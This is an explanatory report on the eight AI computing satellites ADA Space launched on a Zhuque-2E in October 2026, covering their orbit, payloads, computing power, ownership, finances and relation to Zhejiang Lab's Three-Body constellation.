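# The eight AI computing satellites China launched in October 2026: payloads, computing power and operators

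## What did China launch on 14 October 2026, and what is a computing satellite?

On 14 October 2026 China launched eight computing satellites, which are spacecraft whose main payload is a powerful computer. ADA Space, a Chengdu company, built them as Group 02 of its Star Compute programme, which began with 12 satellites in May 2025 and has a target of 2,800. Operators use computing satellites to run artificial-intelligence models in space, mostly on pictures that the satellites or their neighbours have just taken, and a few companies now want to train models there too.

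### The launch

The rocket, a Zhuque-2E with serial number Y4, lifted off at 19:40 Beijing time from the Dongfeng commercial space innovation pilot zone at Jiuquan, in northwest China, carrying ten satellites. Xinhua's *一箭十星 朱雀二号改进型遥四运载火箭发射成功* (2026) lists ADA Space's eight as Xingshidai-39 and Xingshidai-44 to 50. The other two, Guangchuan-03 and 04, are laser-communication test satellites from a subsidiary of LandSpace, the private company that makes the rocket.

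Zhuque-2E has two stages, both of which burn methane with liquid oxygen. *朱雀二号改进型遥四一箭十星，搭载计算星座组网卫星* (宋, 2026) gives its capacity as 4 tonnes to a 500 km orbit of the kind these satellites use. That capacity had to cover ten satellites and the square column that held them inside the nose cone, so the satellites must average less than 400 kg each. The flight was the tenth for the Zhuque-2 family, according to *朱雀二号一箭十星！国星宇航“星算”计划8颗卫星成功入轨* (东方财富网, 2026).

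Accounts differ slightly on whether Group 02 is complete. *China launches eight new satellites to advance space-based AI computing network* (Deng, Global Times, 2026) places the eight in "the first batch of the second group", so the group could include more. ADA Space's announcement of 25 November, reported in 智通财经's *国星宇航(06935)公布星算计划02组AI智算星座的第三方在轨测试情况* (2026), describes Group 02 as eight satellites and mentions no others.

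### The orbit

The astronomer Jonathan McDowell, who catalogues every orbital launch, lists the satellites in Jonathan's Space Report (2026) at a height of 519 to 536 km, with an inclination (the angle between the orbit and the equator) of 97.5 degrees. This is close to the 90 degrees that would take them directly over both poles, so they pass near the poles. Because the angle is more than 90 degrees, they also travel slightly against the Earth's rotation.

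Those extra degrees have a purpose. The Earth bulges at the equator, and the pull of the bulge slowly swivels the plane of any tilted orbit. With the right tilt the plane swivels eastward by about 0.986 degrees a day, which is one full turn a year, and so keeps a constant angle to the Sun as the Earth goes round it. Engineers call such an orbit sun-synchronous. For a circular orbit the condition is

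$$\cos i = -\left(\frac{a}{12{,}352\ \text{km}}\right)^{7/2}$$

where *i* is the inclination and *a* the distance from the centre of the Earth. McDowell's figures give an average *a* of about 6,906 km. The right-hand side then comes to −0.131 and *i* to 97.5 degrees, so the catalogued orbit is sun-synchronous to the precision of the catalogue.

A sun-synchronous orbit can keep any angle to the Sun. ADA Space chose a dawn-dusk orbit, which Xinhua's *Китайская ракета-носитель "Чжуцюэ-2E" успешно вывела в космос 10 спутников* (2026) describes as running along the terminator, the line between day and night. A satellite in this orbit always passes over places where the local time is close to six in the morning or six in the evening. Its orbital plane faces the Sun roughly head-on, so its solar panels stay lit throughout each 95-minute orbit for most of the year. At this height, it still passes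 briefly through the Earth's shadow on every orbit for about three months around one of the solstices.

The launch time is consistent with this orbit. A rocket uses the least fuel to reach a chosen orbital plane if it launches when Earth's rotation carries the launch site through that plane. Beijing time is based on the Sun's position at 120 degrees east, but Jiuquan is near 100 degrees east, where solar time is about 80 minutes earlier. The 19:40 launch therefore took place at about 18:20 local solar time, roughly when the line between day and night was passing over the site.

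### What the satellites carry and what they will test

ADA Space names three types of payload, according to Xinhua's *China's Zhuque-2E rocket launches 10 satellites into space* (2026): high-performance computers, laser terminals for links between satellites and to the ground, and low-light cameras. A Shanghai firm supplied the computers for six of the eight satellites, 上海科技 reports in *太空计算“明珠星座”计划启航，上海东方天算6台太空计算载荷首发入轨* (2026). The orbit probably explains the low-light cameras. A satellite that follows the terminator, the line between day and night, always has twilight beneath it, and an ordinary camera would produce dim pictures with very long shadows.

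The company also named four technologies for testing in orbit:

- a liquid cooling loop in the 10-kilowatt class, to carry heat away from the processors
- very large radiator panels that unfold in space and give that heat off
- a laser communication network
- the training of foundation models, which are large general-purpose AI models that developers adapt to many tasks

Ten kilowatts is about what five electric kettles draw, and a computer turns practically all of the electricity it uses into heat. On the ground, a fan could remove much of that heat. In a vacuum there is no air to blow, and as Deng explains, a satellite has to shed its excess heat mainly as radiation. In practice, the cooling tests therefore come before the training test, because training keeps a processor busy for long stretches and one that overheats after a few minutes is of little use.

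The category is slightly blurred because many satellites already have a chip that runs an AI model on their own pictures. ADA Space distinguishes an "AI application satellite", which processes data for its own tasks, from an "AI computing satellite", which also does computing for other spacecraft and for users on the ground. The eight were designed as the second type, so their laser terminals matter as much as their processors, because others can't send them work without fast links.

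### Why compute in orbit at all?

The oldest reason for processing data in orbit is that a satellite's camera can collect more data than the satellite can send to the ground. A satellite at about 500 km stays in view of a ground station for about twelve minutes at most, and on many of its 15 orbits a day it does not come within range of a given station at all. In *一箭十星！浙产火箭朱雀二号送“算力”上天，太空计算时代真的来了*, 翁 (2026) puts the contact time of a traditional remote-sensing satellite at ten-odd minutes a day. Operators who rent antennas near the poles get more, since a satellite in polar orbit passes there on every orbit. The satellite eventually has to delete any data it cannot send during its contact time.

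In China Daily's *Chinese aerospace leaders engage industrial thrust* (2026), Wang Jian, the director of the research institute Zhejiang Lab in Hangzhou, says nearly 90 percent of satellite data is lost. 翁 gives more than 90 percent and credits an unnamed statistic. Neither article cites a measurement, and Wang leads a computing constellation of his own, so the number is best read as a rough estimate. One article blames too little processing on board, and the other blames too narrow a link. These explanations are compatible, because the link is too narrow for raw pictures and a satellite that can't process them on board has nothing else to send.

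An example with assumed round numbers shows how the bottleneck arises. A satellite takes one picture every 10 seconds for 10 minutes of each of its 15 daily laps, which makes 900 pictures a day. At 1 gigabyte each, they total 900 gigabytes. The satellite has 12 minutes of contact with the ground each day, and its radio sends 1 gigabit (an eighth of a gigabyte) per second. In those 720 seconds it can send 90 gigabytes, or 90 pictures, and the other 810 never reach the ground.

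The loss of exactly 90 percent follows from the assumptions and is not evidence about real satellites. Comparing the things the satellite could send instead is more useful.

| What the satellite sends | Data per day | Link time needed |
|---|---|---|
| All 900 pictures | 900 GB | 120 minutes |
| Only the cloud-free third | 300 GB | 40 minutes |
| A 10-kilobyte report on each picture | 9 MB | less than 0.1 second |

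Clouds cover about two-thirds of the Earth at any moment, which is the reason for the second row. Discarding the cloudy pictures helps, but sending the clear ones would still take more than three times the available contact time. The enormous saving comes only when a model on board reads the pictures and the satellite sends only what it found, such as the coordinates of a fire or a ship. But once the satellite has deleted a picture, nobody on the ground can check what the model missed in it.

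Faster links are an alternative to computing in orbit. A link of 10 gigabits per second would bring down all 900 pictures in the same 12 minutes, with no AI on board, and laser terminals can go well beyond that speed when the sky over the ground station is clear. If the lost data were the only problem, faster links and more ground stations might be the simpler solution.

Delay is harder to fix with a faster link, because the satellite must still wait for its next ground station unless it can relay the data through other satellites. 翁 writes that processing on board can cut the time from taking a picture to delivering information from days to minutes or even seconds, and gives forest fires as the typical case. "Seconds" may be optimistic, because even if a model spots the fire that quickly, the warning still has to reach someone on the ground, which depends on the links.

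A computing satellite can make some decisions without contacting the ground. Yao Kelu, who leads the work on models for Zhejiang Lab's constellation, gives an example in *双星发射！三体计算星座加速组网* (汪 and 盛, 2026). Operators used to find out that cloud had spoiled a picture only after it had been sent down, and then had to schedule another pass. On a satellite launched in July 2026, a model checks the picture in orbit, stops the task if there is too much cloud and plans another attempt for a better moment. This seems to be the most convincing use, since the satellite would otherwise waste camera time and link time on a picture of cloud.

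Another argument for computing satellites is that they could serve users on the ground. 翁 gives the example of a robot surveying a desert or polar region, beyond the reach of mobile networks and unable to carry a large server. It could borrow computing power from a satellite overhead, which would act as a remote data centre and have little need for its camera.

The usual argument for training large language models in orbit is energy, because solar panels in a dawn-dusk orbit work almost around the clock and are unaffected by weather. The downlink example above doesn't apply to this kind of training, since the text is on the ground and has to be sent up. It also doesn't show whether the extra solar energy outweighs the cost of launching and cooling the machines.

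### Parameters, inference and training

An AI model of the kind these satellites run is a very long calculation with adjustable numbers, called parameters, that determine what the model does with its input. Zhejiang Lab's satellite-image model has 8 billion parameters, according to China Daily. Qwen3-32B, the language model from the Chinese company Alibaba that ADA Space used for its training test, has about 32 billion.

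Inference means running a trained model, with its parameters fixed, to produce an answer from an input. For each token (a word or piece of a word), a language model performs roughly one multiplication and one addition per parameter. Qwen3-32B has about 32 billion parameters, so it needs about 64 billion operations per token.

Training is how the parameters get their values. The computer repeats a cycle:

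1. It runs the model on some data, as in inference. This is the forward pass.
2. It measures how far the output is from the right answer. The size of the error is the loss.
3. It works backwards through the calculation to find out how a small change in each parameter would change the loss. These values are the gradients.
4. It shifts the parameters slightly in the direction that reduces the loss.

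The backward pass takes about twice as many operations as the forward pass, so training takes about three times as many operations per token as inference. Training increases the memory requirement even more. A computer can run Qwen3-32B in about 32 gigabytes by storing each parameter in one byte. To train the whole model by a common method, it also has to store the gradients, a more precise copy of the parameters and running averages of past gradients, for a total of about 16 bytes per parameter, or 512 gigabytes. A satellite that can easily run a model may therefore have far too little memory to train it.

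### Units of computing power

Reports on the satellites give computing power in POPS or PFLOPS. POPS stands for peta-operations per second, or a thousand trillion (10<sup>15</sup>) calculations a second, usually on whole numbers. PFLOPS is the same rate for floating-point numbers, which computers store in a form of scientific notation. Chinese reports often shorten POPS to "P", so 翁's figure of 50P for the programme's total in orbit means 50 thousand trillion operations a second.

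Such a figure means little without the number format. Both units usually refer here to 8-bit numbers, which have 256 possible values. The whole-number format, INT8, spaces them evenly from −128 to 127. The floating-point format, FP8, uses some of its bits for an exponent, so its values are closer together near zero. In one common version, values are about 0.002 apart near zero and 32 apart near the maximum of 448. This suits training, where some gradients are thousands of times smaller than others and even spacing would round the small ones to zero.

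Numbers with fewer bits take less memory and less time to process. Chips that handle both 8-bit and 16-bit arithmetic typically run 8-bit operations about twice as fast, so a manufacturer can quote a speed about twice as high for the same chip by using FP8, an 8-bit format, instead of a 16-bit one.

The quoted rates are also nominal, meaning they assume the processor never has to wait for data. ADA Space rates one of the eight satellites at 32 PFLOPS in FP8, according to 智通财经. Qwen3-32B needs 64 billion operations per token, so at that rate it would read or write 500,000 tokens a second. A real system is much slower, often because the processor has to wait for parameters to arrive from memory. On a satellite, limited power and cooling can lower the rate further.

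## Who built the eight satellites, and who owns and operates them?

ADA Space designed and assembled all eight satellites, and most likely operates them too. It is less clear who owns them, because ADA Space usually sells the satellites it builds, and the organisation a satellite is named after may have no stake in it.

### ADA Space

Lu Chuan, an engineer with a background in AI and communications, founded the company in Chengdu and is still its chairman. It was incorporated on 3 May 2018 with registered capital of 1 million yuan, according to its incorporation details on HKEXnews, the Hong Kong stock exchange's filing site. Wang Lei, the chief executive, joined a month later. He had been deputy director of the satellite remote-sensing department at China's National Disaster Reduction Center.

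Much of the detail about ADA Space's business comes from the draft prospectus it filed for its Hong Kong listing, which HKEXnews published in May 2026, five months before the launch. The prospectus is detailed, but the company wrote it to sell shares.

Some English-language reports confuse ADA Space, a private company, with China Aerospace Science and Technology Corporation, a separate and much larger state-owned company that makes the Long March rockets. Taibo Network's *WGDC2026* (2026), for instance, introduces Wang as the chief executive of the state-owned company. This looks like a machine-translation error for ADA Space's Chinese name, Guoxing Yuhang.

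ADA Space started with computers for satellites and later moved on to whole satellites. Until July 2021 it developed AI payloads itself and worked with other companies on the spacecraft that carried them. The seven satellites developed jointly, including its first AI application satellite, launched in December 2018, have all left orbit. By early May 2026 ADA Space had completed 14 missions and put 27 satellites into orbit, 15 of which were still there. If none of those has come down since, the October launch enlarged the fleet by about half, to 23.

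ADA Space also lost two AI payloads worth about 1.8 million yuan in February 2021 because of a fault involving another company's rocket, according to the risk factors in the Chinese version on HKEXnews. In January 2026 a launch failure destroyed two satellites.

### The Taizhou factory and the suppliers

The eight satellites were completed in Taizhou, on the coast of Zhejiang province, according to 翁. ADA Space opened a 4,432-square-metre site there in February 2026 to design, develop and test satellites. The company held a send-off ceremony for the eight at the site on 1 September, according to 第一财经's *国星宇航“星算”计划02组首批8颗卫星将于近期择机发射* (2026). That was about seven months after the site opened, which fits the six to nine months that ADA Space quotes for developing and testing a satellite.

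Taizhou is one of several ADA Space sites. Engineers in Chengdu design the satellites, a base in Jiaxing tests them in a vacuum and on vibration tables, and a plant in Chongzhou has been 3D-printing metal structures since October 2025. In May, ADA Space planned for Taizhou to produce ten satellites in 2026 and 20 in 2027. The site completed the five satellites of Group 03 on 13 November, according to *上市十日，国星宇航的“太空AI”账本* on the investor blog 财富号. Together with the eight launched in October, that makes 13, so Taizhou seems to be ahead of the plan.

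ADA Space says it developed all eight satellites itself, according to 凤凰网's *国星宇航一箭八星成功发射，“星算”计划02组卫星入轨* (2026). This can only refer to the satellites as a whole, because the Shanghai firm Dongfang Tiansuan supplied the computers for six of them. According to its own filing, ADA Space buys off-the-shelf computing modules, fits backups in case one fails, and replaces some aerospace-grade components with cheaper industrial ones. It also has a one-year agreement under which an outside firm develops AI computing modules. ADA Space may use the results only in mainland China, and the developer can license them to others.

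It has more than one source of laser terminals. It bought some from a Shanghai company in 2024, and in April 2025 it signed a research agreement with another maker, Xingyao Guangyu. It expected to work with Xingyao Guangyu on the constellation after Group 01.

ADA Space's five largest suppliers accounted for 57.2 percent of its purchases in 2025. The largest was an AI company in Guangdong, which sold it software and hardware for 166 million yuan. A state-owned launch company in Shanghai was second, at 112 million yuan. ADA Space reports no shortages or quality problems that materially affected its operations between 2023 and May 2026, and says it uses several suppliers for core parts.

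### How ADA Space sells a satellite

Group 01, launched in May 2025, is the best guide to how ownership works. A state-owned company in Sichuan, which the draft prospectus calls Customer L, took ten of the 12 satellites on a finance lease. The arrangement works like a car lease that ends in ownership:

1. Customer L chose the satellites and agreed the specifications with ADA Space.
2. Leasing companies bought them from ADA Space and leased them to Customer L.
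3. Customer L inspected and accepted the satellites. From then on it carried the risk of loss or damage.
4. The leasing companies remain the legal owners until Customer L has made all its payments.

The other two probably belong to Zhejiang Lab. ADA Space reports orders from a research institution in Zhejiang for two computing satellites and for payload services on ten more, and those numbers match Group 01.

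ADA Space may stay involved with a satellite after selling it. It offers buyers free telemetry, tracking and command, which means monitoring the satellite's health, following its orbit and sending it instructions. In exchange, it used to receive rights to use or sell the satellite's data. So the company operating a satellite could be neither its legal owner nor its main user.

This arrangement changed in February 2026, when ADA Space gave up its surveying and mapping certificate. It can still control satellites, but customers must now directly hire a qualified third party to acquire the images, transmit them to the ground and decode them. If the eight follow this model, ADA Space keeps the spacecraft working and another firm handles the images from their low-light cameras.

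Some of the eight satellites probably had buyers before launch. In early May, ADA Space had orders for 37 AI satellites, worth 1.23 billion yuan, and had booked a launch for eight satellites in 2026. The October flight fits that booking. However, the order figures do not show who bought which satellite, and ADA Space has also launched satellites for its own research.

### The names on the eight satellites

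东方财富网 and 凤凰网 give the same list, with a name and a Xingshidai number for each satellite. The names don't reliably show who owns the satellites.

| Xingshidai number | Name | Organisation behind the name | Evidence of its role |
|---|---|---|---|
| 39 | Dong Taikong ("East Space") | Unclear from the name | Name only |
| 44 | Dongfang Tiansuan | Shanghai maker of space computers | Supplied computers for six of the eight |
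| 45 | Liansheng Guoxing-1 | Liansheng | Name only, combined with ADA Space's own |
| 46 | Miniso Yoyo | Miniso, a retail chain | Name only, probably marketing |
| 47 | Dialogue | A television programme | Name only, probably publicity |
| 48 | Sichuan Science and Technology | Unclear which institution | Name only |
| 49 | BLT | Metal 3D-printing company | Name only, but could be a supplier |
| 50 | Tiantie Technology–Satellite Vibration Isolation | Tiantie, a maker of rail and vibration-damping products | Signed an agreement in 2025, probably supplied hardware |

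Dongfang Tiansuan is the only partner on the list with a documented contribution to the hardware. The evidence is next strongest for Tiantie, which signed a cooperation agreement with ADA Space in October 2025 for a "Tiantie computing satellite", according to Taibo Network's *The "Libra 10" satellite made its debut* (2025). The satellite's name also advertises vibration isolation, which protects equipment from shaking, and this suggests that the satellite carries that product. But the agreement could also be for a purchase or a sponsorship.

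BLT's role is more speculative. ADA Space prints satellite structures from metal and BLT also works in metal printing, so it could have supplied machines or parts. It could equally have paid to reach other satellite makers as potential customers.

A naming deal is the simplest explanation for Miniso and *Dialogue*. ADA Space lists "satellite based marketing services" among its smaller lines of business, and a retail chain has no obvious need for a computer in orbit. This is an inference, because the published list of names contains no prices or terms. The list also doesn't assign any of these organisations ownership of a satellite or a right to its data.

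### Yusuan Xinghe's two satellites

Yusuan Xinghe, which is not on the list, claims two satellites from this launch. It announced that the first two computing satellites of its "Pazhou" group had entered orbit at 19:40 on 14 October, but it does not identify the satellites or their operator. The announcement appears in a promotional article, 中金在线's *宇算星河打破“天上拍照、地面计算”范式* (2026), which compares the company to OpenAI. Yusuan Xinghe plans 24 satellites within three years.

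The stated time matches the minute the Zhuque-2E lifted off, so the claim almost certainly refers to this rocket. Two of the satellites on board were laser test satellites from LandSpace's subsidiary Lanta Intelligence. They would be a strange choice to start a computing constellation, which leaves the eight from ADA Space.

Most likely, Yusuan Xinghe ordered two of the eight satellites, much as Customer L took ten of Group 01, and ADA Space operates them on its behalf. Yusuan Xinghe may instead have bought only computing time or a share in two satellites. It is unclear which two they are, and the names don't settle it, since a satellite called Miniso Yoyo could belong to someone other than Miniso.

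Adding up China's announced computing constellations would count some of the same spacecraft two or even three times. ADA Space counts all eight satellites as Group 02 of Star Compute, Yusuan Xinghe apparently counts two of them as the beginning of Pazhou, and Dongfang Tiansuan presented its six computers as the start of a "Pearl" constellation.

### LandSpace and Lanta Intelligence

LandSpace sold the launch service. Ma Haijing, who runs its marketing department, told Yicai Global (*China's LandSpace Sends 10 New Satellites Into Space*, 2026) that combining satellites from different customers on one rocket fills more of its capacity and helps lower each customer's cost. Ma also called the flight a breakthrough for LandSpace's commercial services in space computing.

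Under ADA Space's usual launch contracts, the launch company is responsible while it transports and prepares the rocket. ADA Space bears the risk to its satellites from ignition until they separate from the rocket, and it may buy insurance against a failure. LandSpace would therefore not normally have had to replace the eight satellites if the rocket had failed in flight.

Lanta Intelligence's satellites, Guangchuan-03 and 04, continue a test programme whose first pair flew on another Zhuque-2E in November 2024.

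### The 108 partners

ADA Space describes Star Compute as a joint project with 108 universities, research institutes, listed companies and investment firms, 东方财富网 reports. The agreements ADA Space describes are much looser than joint ownership of the network. Its research partnerships usually begin with a framework agreement that runs for three years, five years or indefinitely. Each side keeps the intellectual property from its own part of the work, and the two settle the rights to joint results separately.

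The release of Group 02 in Tai'an, Shandong, in October 2025 shows how a company can become a partner. Taibo Network reports that ADA Space and its co-hosts gave partner certificates to ten firms, and that ADA Space signed cooperation agreements with three others, including Tiantie. The ten probably included the laser-terminal maker Xingyao Guangyu, whose name seems to have been mistranslated as "Star Remote Optical". Some of the 108 partners are therefore probably suppliers, and others may have done little beyond signing. The number is evidence of interest in the project, but only weak evidence that 108 organisations are paying for satellites.

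### Who pays ADA Space

In 2025, ADA Space still earned about 63 percent of its revenue from what it calls satellite-based solutions, such as 3D models of cities and software that helps local governments monitor them. Satellites and related services brought in 37 percent, up from less than 1 percent two years earlier.

| Million yuan | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 507.5 | 553.5 | 702.7 |
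| Revenue from satellites and related services | 3.2 | 91.0 | 256.7 |
| Gross profit | 71.1 | 210.2 | 143.2 |
| Research and development | 53.5 | 142.0 | 151.7 |
| Loss for the year | 139.3 | 177.2 | 255.9 |

ADA Space has so far made little money on its satellites. Those it delivered in 2025 sold for an average of 18.7 million yuan and cost 17.3 million, mostly for materials and the launch, leaving a margin of about 8 percent before research, administration and other overheads. The company blames its losses on research spending, administrative costs and swings in the margin on its ground business, and expects mass production to help.

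ADA Space's revenue in the first half of 2026 was 226 million yuan, according to 东方财富网's *国星宇航今日登陆港股市场* (2026). This is under a third of the 2025 total, but half-years are hard to compare because the company typically books part of a satellite's revenue only after delivery in orbit. Orders grew much faster, and by 20 October it had 114 AI satellites to deliver, three times as many as in early May. These orders were worth 3.475 billion yuan.

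Much of ADA Space's revenue comes from the state. Its five largest customers provided 78 percent of revenue in 2025. Four of them were state-owned companies or a state research institute, and these four provided about 52 percent. Only one of the 17 customers that bought satellite-based solutions in 2024 bought them again in 2025. ADA Space says this is because its contracts are large projects that often last more than a year.

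Customer L paid ADA Space 120 million yuan for satellites and related services in 2025, which made it the second-largest customer. ADA Space also rented an exhibition hall and offices from Customer L for 44 million yuan. ADA Space's gross margin on its sales to Customer L was only 4.7 percent, compared with more than 30 percent on sales to two other companies that were both customers and suppliers. ADA Space says it negotiated the sales and the rent separately and at arm's length. Still, its biggest satellite sale ever was to its landlord at a very thin margin, so the sale isn't strong evidence of open-market demand for computing in orbit.

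Customers can also be slow to pay. At the end of 2025 they owed ADA Space 630 million yuan, nearly 11 months of revenue, and 284 million of that was more than two years old, according to 财富号. The blog attributes the delays to state-owned customers' long approval procedures.

### Shareholders and the state

ADA Space listed in Hong Kong on 13 November 2026, a month after the launch. It sold 30.12 million shares at HK$24.90 each and raised HK$652 million (about US$84 million) after costs, according to 东方财富网's *国星宇航登陆港交所主板 港股迎来“太空AI第一股”* (2026). The shares closed the first day at HK$24.02, giving the company a market value of HK$14.47 billion.

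The new shares in ADA Space's listing made up about 5 percent of the enlarged total, according to 东方财富网's *“太空AI第一股”国星宇航登陆港股，上市首日早盘两度破发* (2026), so earlier investors kept about 95 percent. 财富号 names Hongtai Fund, Galaxy Group and Hengjian Investment among the company's backers. ADA Space's directors knew of no shareholder with more than 5 percent who had an interest in any of its five largest customers or suppliers.

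The Chinese state regulates and promotes ADA Space as well as buying from it. Every satellite needs approval from the National Development and Reform Commission, the central planning agency, before launch, and the commission cleared 60 of ADA Space's satellites in February 2025. The industry ministry gave the company an AI innovation award in 2021 and selected its space computing centre for a national computing programme in June 2025, according to the company history on HKEXnews. Local governments also support the company. For example, a deputy mayor of Tai'an helped to present Group 02 in October 2025.

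## Which earlier satellites do the eight join?

The eight satellites join Group 01, a set of 12 that ADA Space launched in May 2025. 第一财经 reported before the October launch that the two groups are supposed to work as one network. ADA Space also had three older computing satellites in orbit as of May 2026, one launched in February 2024 and two in September 2024. One of the September satellites carried a computer from Zhejiang Lab, which later supplied the main payloads of Group 01.

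### The September 2024 computer

On 24 September 2024, a Jielong-3 rocket launched eight satellites from the sea near Haiyang, in Shandong province. One of them, ADA Space's Xingshidai-21, carried Zhijia X2, a palm-sized computer weighing less than a kilogram. Qianjiang Evening News (2024) gives its nominal computing power as 32 TOPS, or 32 trillion operations a second. A thousand TOPS make one POPS.

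Li Chao, who helps run the lab's space computing centre, said the Zhijia X2 computer could compress satellite pictures tenfold without harming their quality. One picture can take up 4 to 5 gigabytes. The computer could also recognise thick cloud, so that the satellite took fewer useless pictures, and repair some faults in its own software. Its predecessor, Zhijia X1, had been in orbit since February and had run more than a hundred tests. The new model used half as much power and was at least 30 percent smaller and lighter.

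Xingshidai-21 and its twin, Xingshidai-22, also carried laser terminals for links between satellites. An ADA Space subsidiary developed the pair with Haixing Guanglian (氦星光联), a laser company that later worked on Group 01.

### From the announcement to the launch

ADA Space announced Star Compute in November 2024 at the World Internet Conference in Wuzhen. ADA Space's founder, Lu Chuan, presented the programme with partners, according to IT之家's *国星宇航“星算”计划 03 组卫星下线、近期择机发射，目标 2800 颗算力卫星组网* (2026). Zhejiang Lab started its Three-Body Computing Constellation at the same event.

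The first satellites were ready about half a year later. 何 and 盛 (2025) describe a rushed project involving more than 100 pieces of hardware, over 200 pieces of software and nearly a million lines of code. During a joint test of the 12 satellites' equipment, a mistake short-circuited a computer and a router, and the team had to reconnect about a thousand cables by hand.

A Long March 2D rocket launched the 12 satellites from Jiuquan at 12:12 Beijing time on 14 May 2025. CGTN (2025) reports that ADA Space built the satellites and that Zhejiang Lab supplied their AI computers and the equipment they use to communicate with each other.

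### What Group 01 carries

The 12 satellites have a combined nominal computing power of 5 POPS and 30 terabytes of storage, according to Xinhua's *China launches space computing satellite constellation* (2025). That averages about 417 TOPS and 2.5 terabytes per satellite. At Li's figure of 5 gigabytes per picture, the group could store about 6,000 pictures.

The 12 satellites don't all have the same computing power. 何 and 盛 report that the most powerful one reaches 744 TOPS. That is 23 times the rating of Zhijia X2. If all 12 had that much, the total would be nearly 9 POPS, which is more than they actually have, so at most six or seven can have the full amount. ADA Space lists a 744-TOPS computer among the AI payloads it developed itself, but Zhejiang Lab says it developed the computers on all 12 satellites. It is unclear how they divided the work.

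CGTN calls 5 POPS comparable to some of the world's top supercomputers, "depending on the type of calculations involved". The type matters because supercomputers are usually ranked on 64-bit arithmetic, which takes far more work per operation than the 8-bit arithmetic usually behind a figure in POPS. The chips that run AI models on the ground are a fairer comparison. Nvidia's H100, a data-centre processor from 2022, is rated at about 2 POPS for 8-bit whole numbers, so the 12 spacecraft of Group 01 together have roughly the nominal computing power of two or three H100s.

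Each satellite can exchange data with others by laser at up to 100 gigabits a second, ten times the rate of the team's previous terminals. 何 and 盛 explain that this is difficult because both satellites are moving at about 7 kilometres a second and the beam has to hit a terminal the width of a teacup from as far as 1,500 kilometres away.

Satellites 01 and 02 of Group 01 also carry detectors for the polarization of cosmic X-rays, according to Science and Technology Daily (2025). Polarization is the direction in which the waves vibrate, and astronomers can use it to learn about the magnetic fields where the X-rays came from. Guangxi University and the National Astronomical Observatories of the Chinese Academy of Sciences developed the detectors, mainly to study gamma-ray bursts.

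### One group of satellites, two constellations

ADA Space counts the 12 satellites as Group 01 of Star Compute, for which it plans 2,800 satellites. Zhejiang Lab counts them as the start of the Three-Body Computing Constellation, for which it plans about 1,000. Both descriptions are correct. According to Tianjiang Shuo's *World's First Space Computing Constellation Successfully Launched*, ADA Space developed the satellites, and Zhejiang Lab developed their core payloads to its own Three-Body standard.

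Many reports nevertheless treat the two plans as one. Mexico Business News' *China Launches 12 Satellites for Space-Based Data Network* (2025) describes the launch as the start of a Three-Body network of 2,800 satellites. China in Space's *ADA Space Eyes Launching 2,800 AI Satellites* says both organisations are working towards that number. TRT Balkan's *China's three-body solution* combines ADA Space's 2,800 satellites with Zhejiang Lab's target of 1,000 POPS. It also lists "Zhijiang Laboratory" as a partner of Zhejiang Lab, although the two are translations of the same name.

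The two plans are easy to confuse because they were announced together in Wuzhen and shared a first launch. Translation probably added to the confusion. Zhejiang Lab describes its constellation as 千星规模, meaning on the scale of a thousand satellites. China Daily's *China launches space computing satellite constellation* (2025) rendered this as "thousands of satellites", so a reader who then saw the figure 2,800 would have had no reason to suspect a second plan.

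The merged plan makes little sense as engineering. Spreading 1,000 POPS over 2,800 satellites gives 0.36 POPS each, which is less than the average of the first 12. Zhejiang Lab's actual plan is for about 1 POPS per satellite, more than twice the Group 01 average. *国星宇航一箭八星发射圆满成功 “星算”计划预计2030年前完成千星规模组网和商用* (温, 2026) reports that ADA Space's target for Star Compute is at least a hundred times higher than the lab's.

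The Hangzhou government's *China demonstrates AI computing power in outer space with satellite network breakthrough* gives the target for the lab's constellation as "100 quintillion operations per second", or 100,000 POPS. This is most likely a translation error. The lab's Chinese phrase for the target is 百亿亿, literally "a hundred hundred-million hundred-millions", which is one quintillion, or 1,000 POPS. The lab was still using this lower figure in July 2026.

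Zhejiang Lab's timetable has changed more than its target of about 1,000 satellites. At the launch in May 2025, it planned to have more than 50 computing satellites in orbit by the end of that year, according to Xinhua. A month later, 何 and 盛 gave 2035 as the deadline for all 1,000. By July 2026 the lab was aiming for about 100 by 2027 and about 1,000 by 2032, according to the Hangzhou government's *Space-AI computing solutions paving way for faster smart tech development* (2026). The lab had only 14 in orbit at the time, far fewer than it had planned for the end of 2025, but its final deadline was now about three years earlier.

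### Does Zhejiang Lab have a part in Group 02?

The lab probably did not contribute to the eight satellites. 凤凰网 and 温 both credit all eight to ADA Space and do not mention the lab in connection with them, whereas the lab was prominent in coverage of the Group 01 launch. Dongfang Tiansuan made the computers for six of the eight. The maker of the other two computers is not public, so the lab could still have contributed.

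The lab had also begun adding satellites without ADA Space. On 24 July 2026, a Lijian-1 rocket launched two satellites for the Three-Body constellation, both from other makers. One carries a processor from the Chinese chip company MetaX, and the other runs weather models, as 汪 and 盛 describe. Since then, the two constellations have shared only their first 12 satellites.

| Launch | Satellites | Star Compute | Three-Body |
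|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | 12 from ADA Space | Group 01 | First 12 |
| July 2026 | 2 from other makers | Not members | Members |
| October 2026 | 8 from ADA Space | Group 02 | Probably not members |
| Total | 22 | 20 | Probably 14 |

The lab probably bought two of the Group 01 satellites, but 戴 (2026), in *把AI送入近地轨道，让算力在星辰间流转*, reports that the lab's policy is neither to make nor to own satellites. The lab may have adopted this policy after the purchase, or another organization may hold the two satellites on its behalf.

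The lab supplied the communication equipment on Group 01, and the terminals on Group 02 will have to be compatible with it. That equipment could therefore affect how well the new satellites work with the old ones, even if the lab had no part in building Group 02.

The orbits may also make it harder to link the two groups by laser. Next Spaceflight's *Space Computing Constellation* lists Group 01's orbit as sun-synchronous, like Group 02's. But Group 01 took off at about 10:50 local solar time and Group 02 at about 18:20. If each rocket flew straight into its orbital plane, the two planes cross at roughly 70 degrees. Satellites that follow each other in the same plane stay at nearly constant distances, so their lasers have a fairly steady target, whereas the distance and direction between satellites in crossing planes change constantly. The experiments planned for Group 01 already included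 laser links between satellites in different planes, according to Yicai Global's *China Launches Satellite Group to Boost Space Computing Power, Xinhua Reports*.

### What Group 01 did in its first nine months

*三体计算星座实现星间组网突破 十个AI模型完成在轨验证* (江 and 陈, 2026) reports that the team had ten AI models and applications working in orbit by February 2026. Engineers had uploaded six of them after the launch, including a weather model with 150 million parameters and a model that identifies surface features such as water. The number reached 20 by July. This is good evidence that the team can install new software on satellites in orbit, but weak evidence of how well any of the models works.

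The two largest models have 8 billion parameters each. One analyses pictures of the ground, and the other analyses astronomical signals that change over time. Zhejiang Lab says the network could run a model with up to 140 billion parameters. That is more than 17 times the size of any model the lab has reported running there, so the figure is probably a calculated limit.

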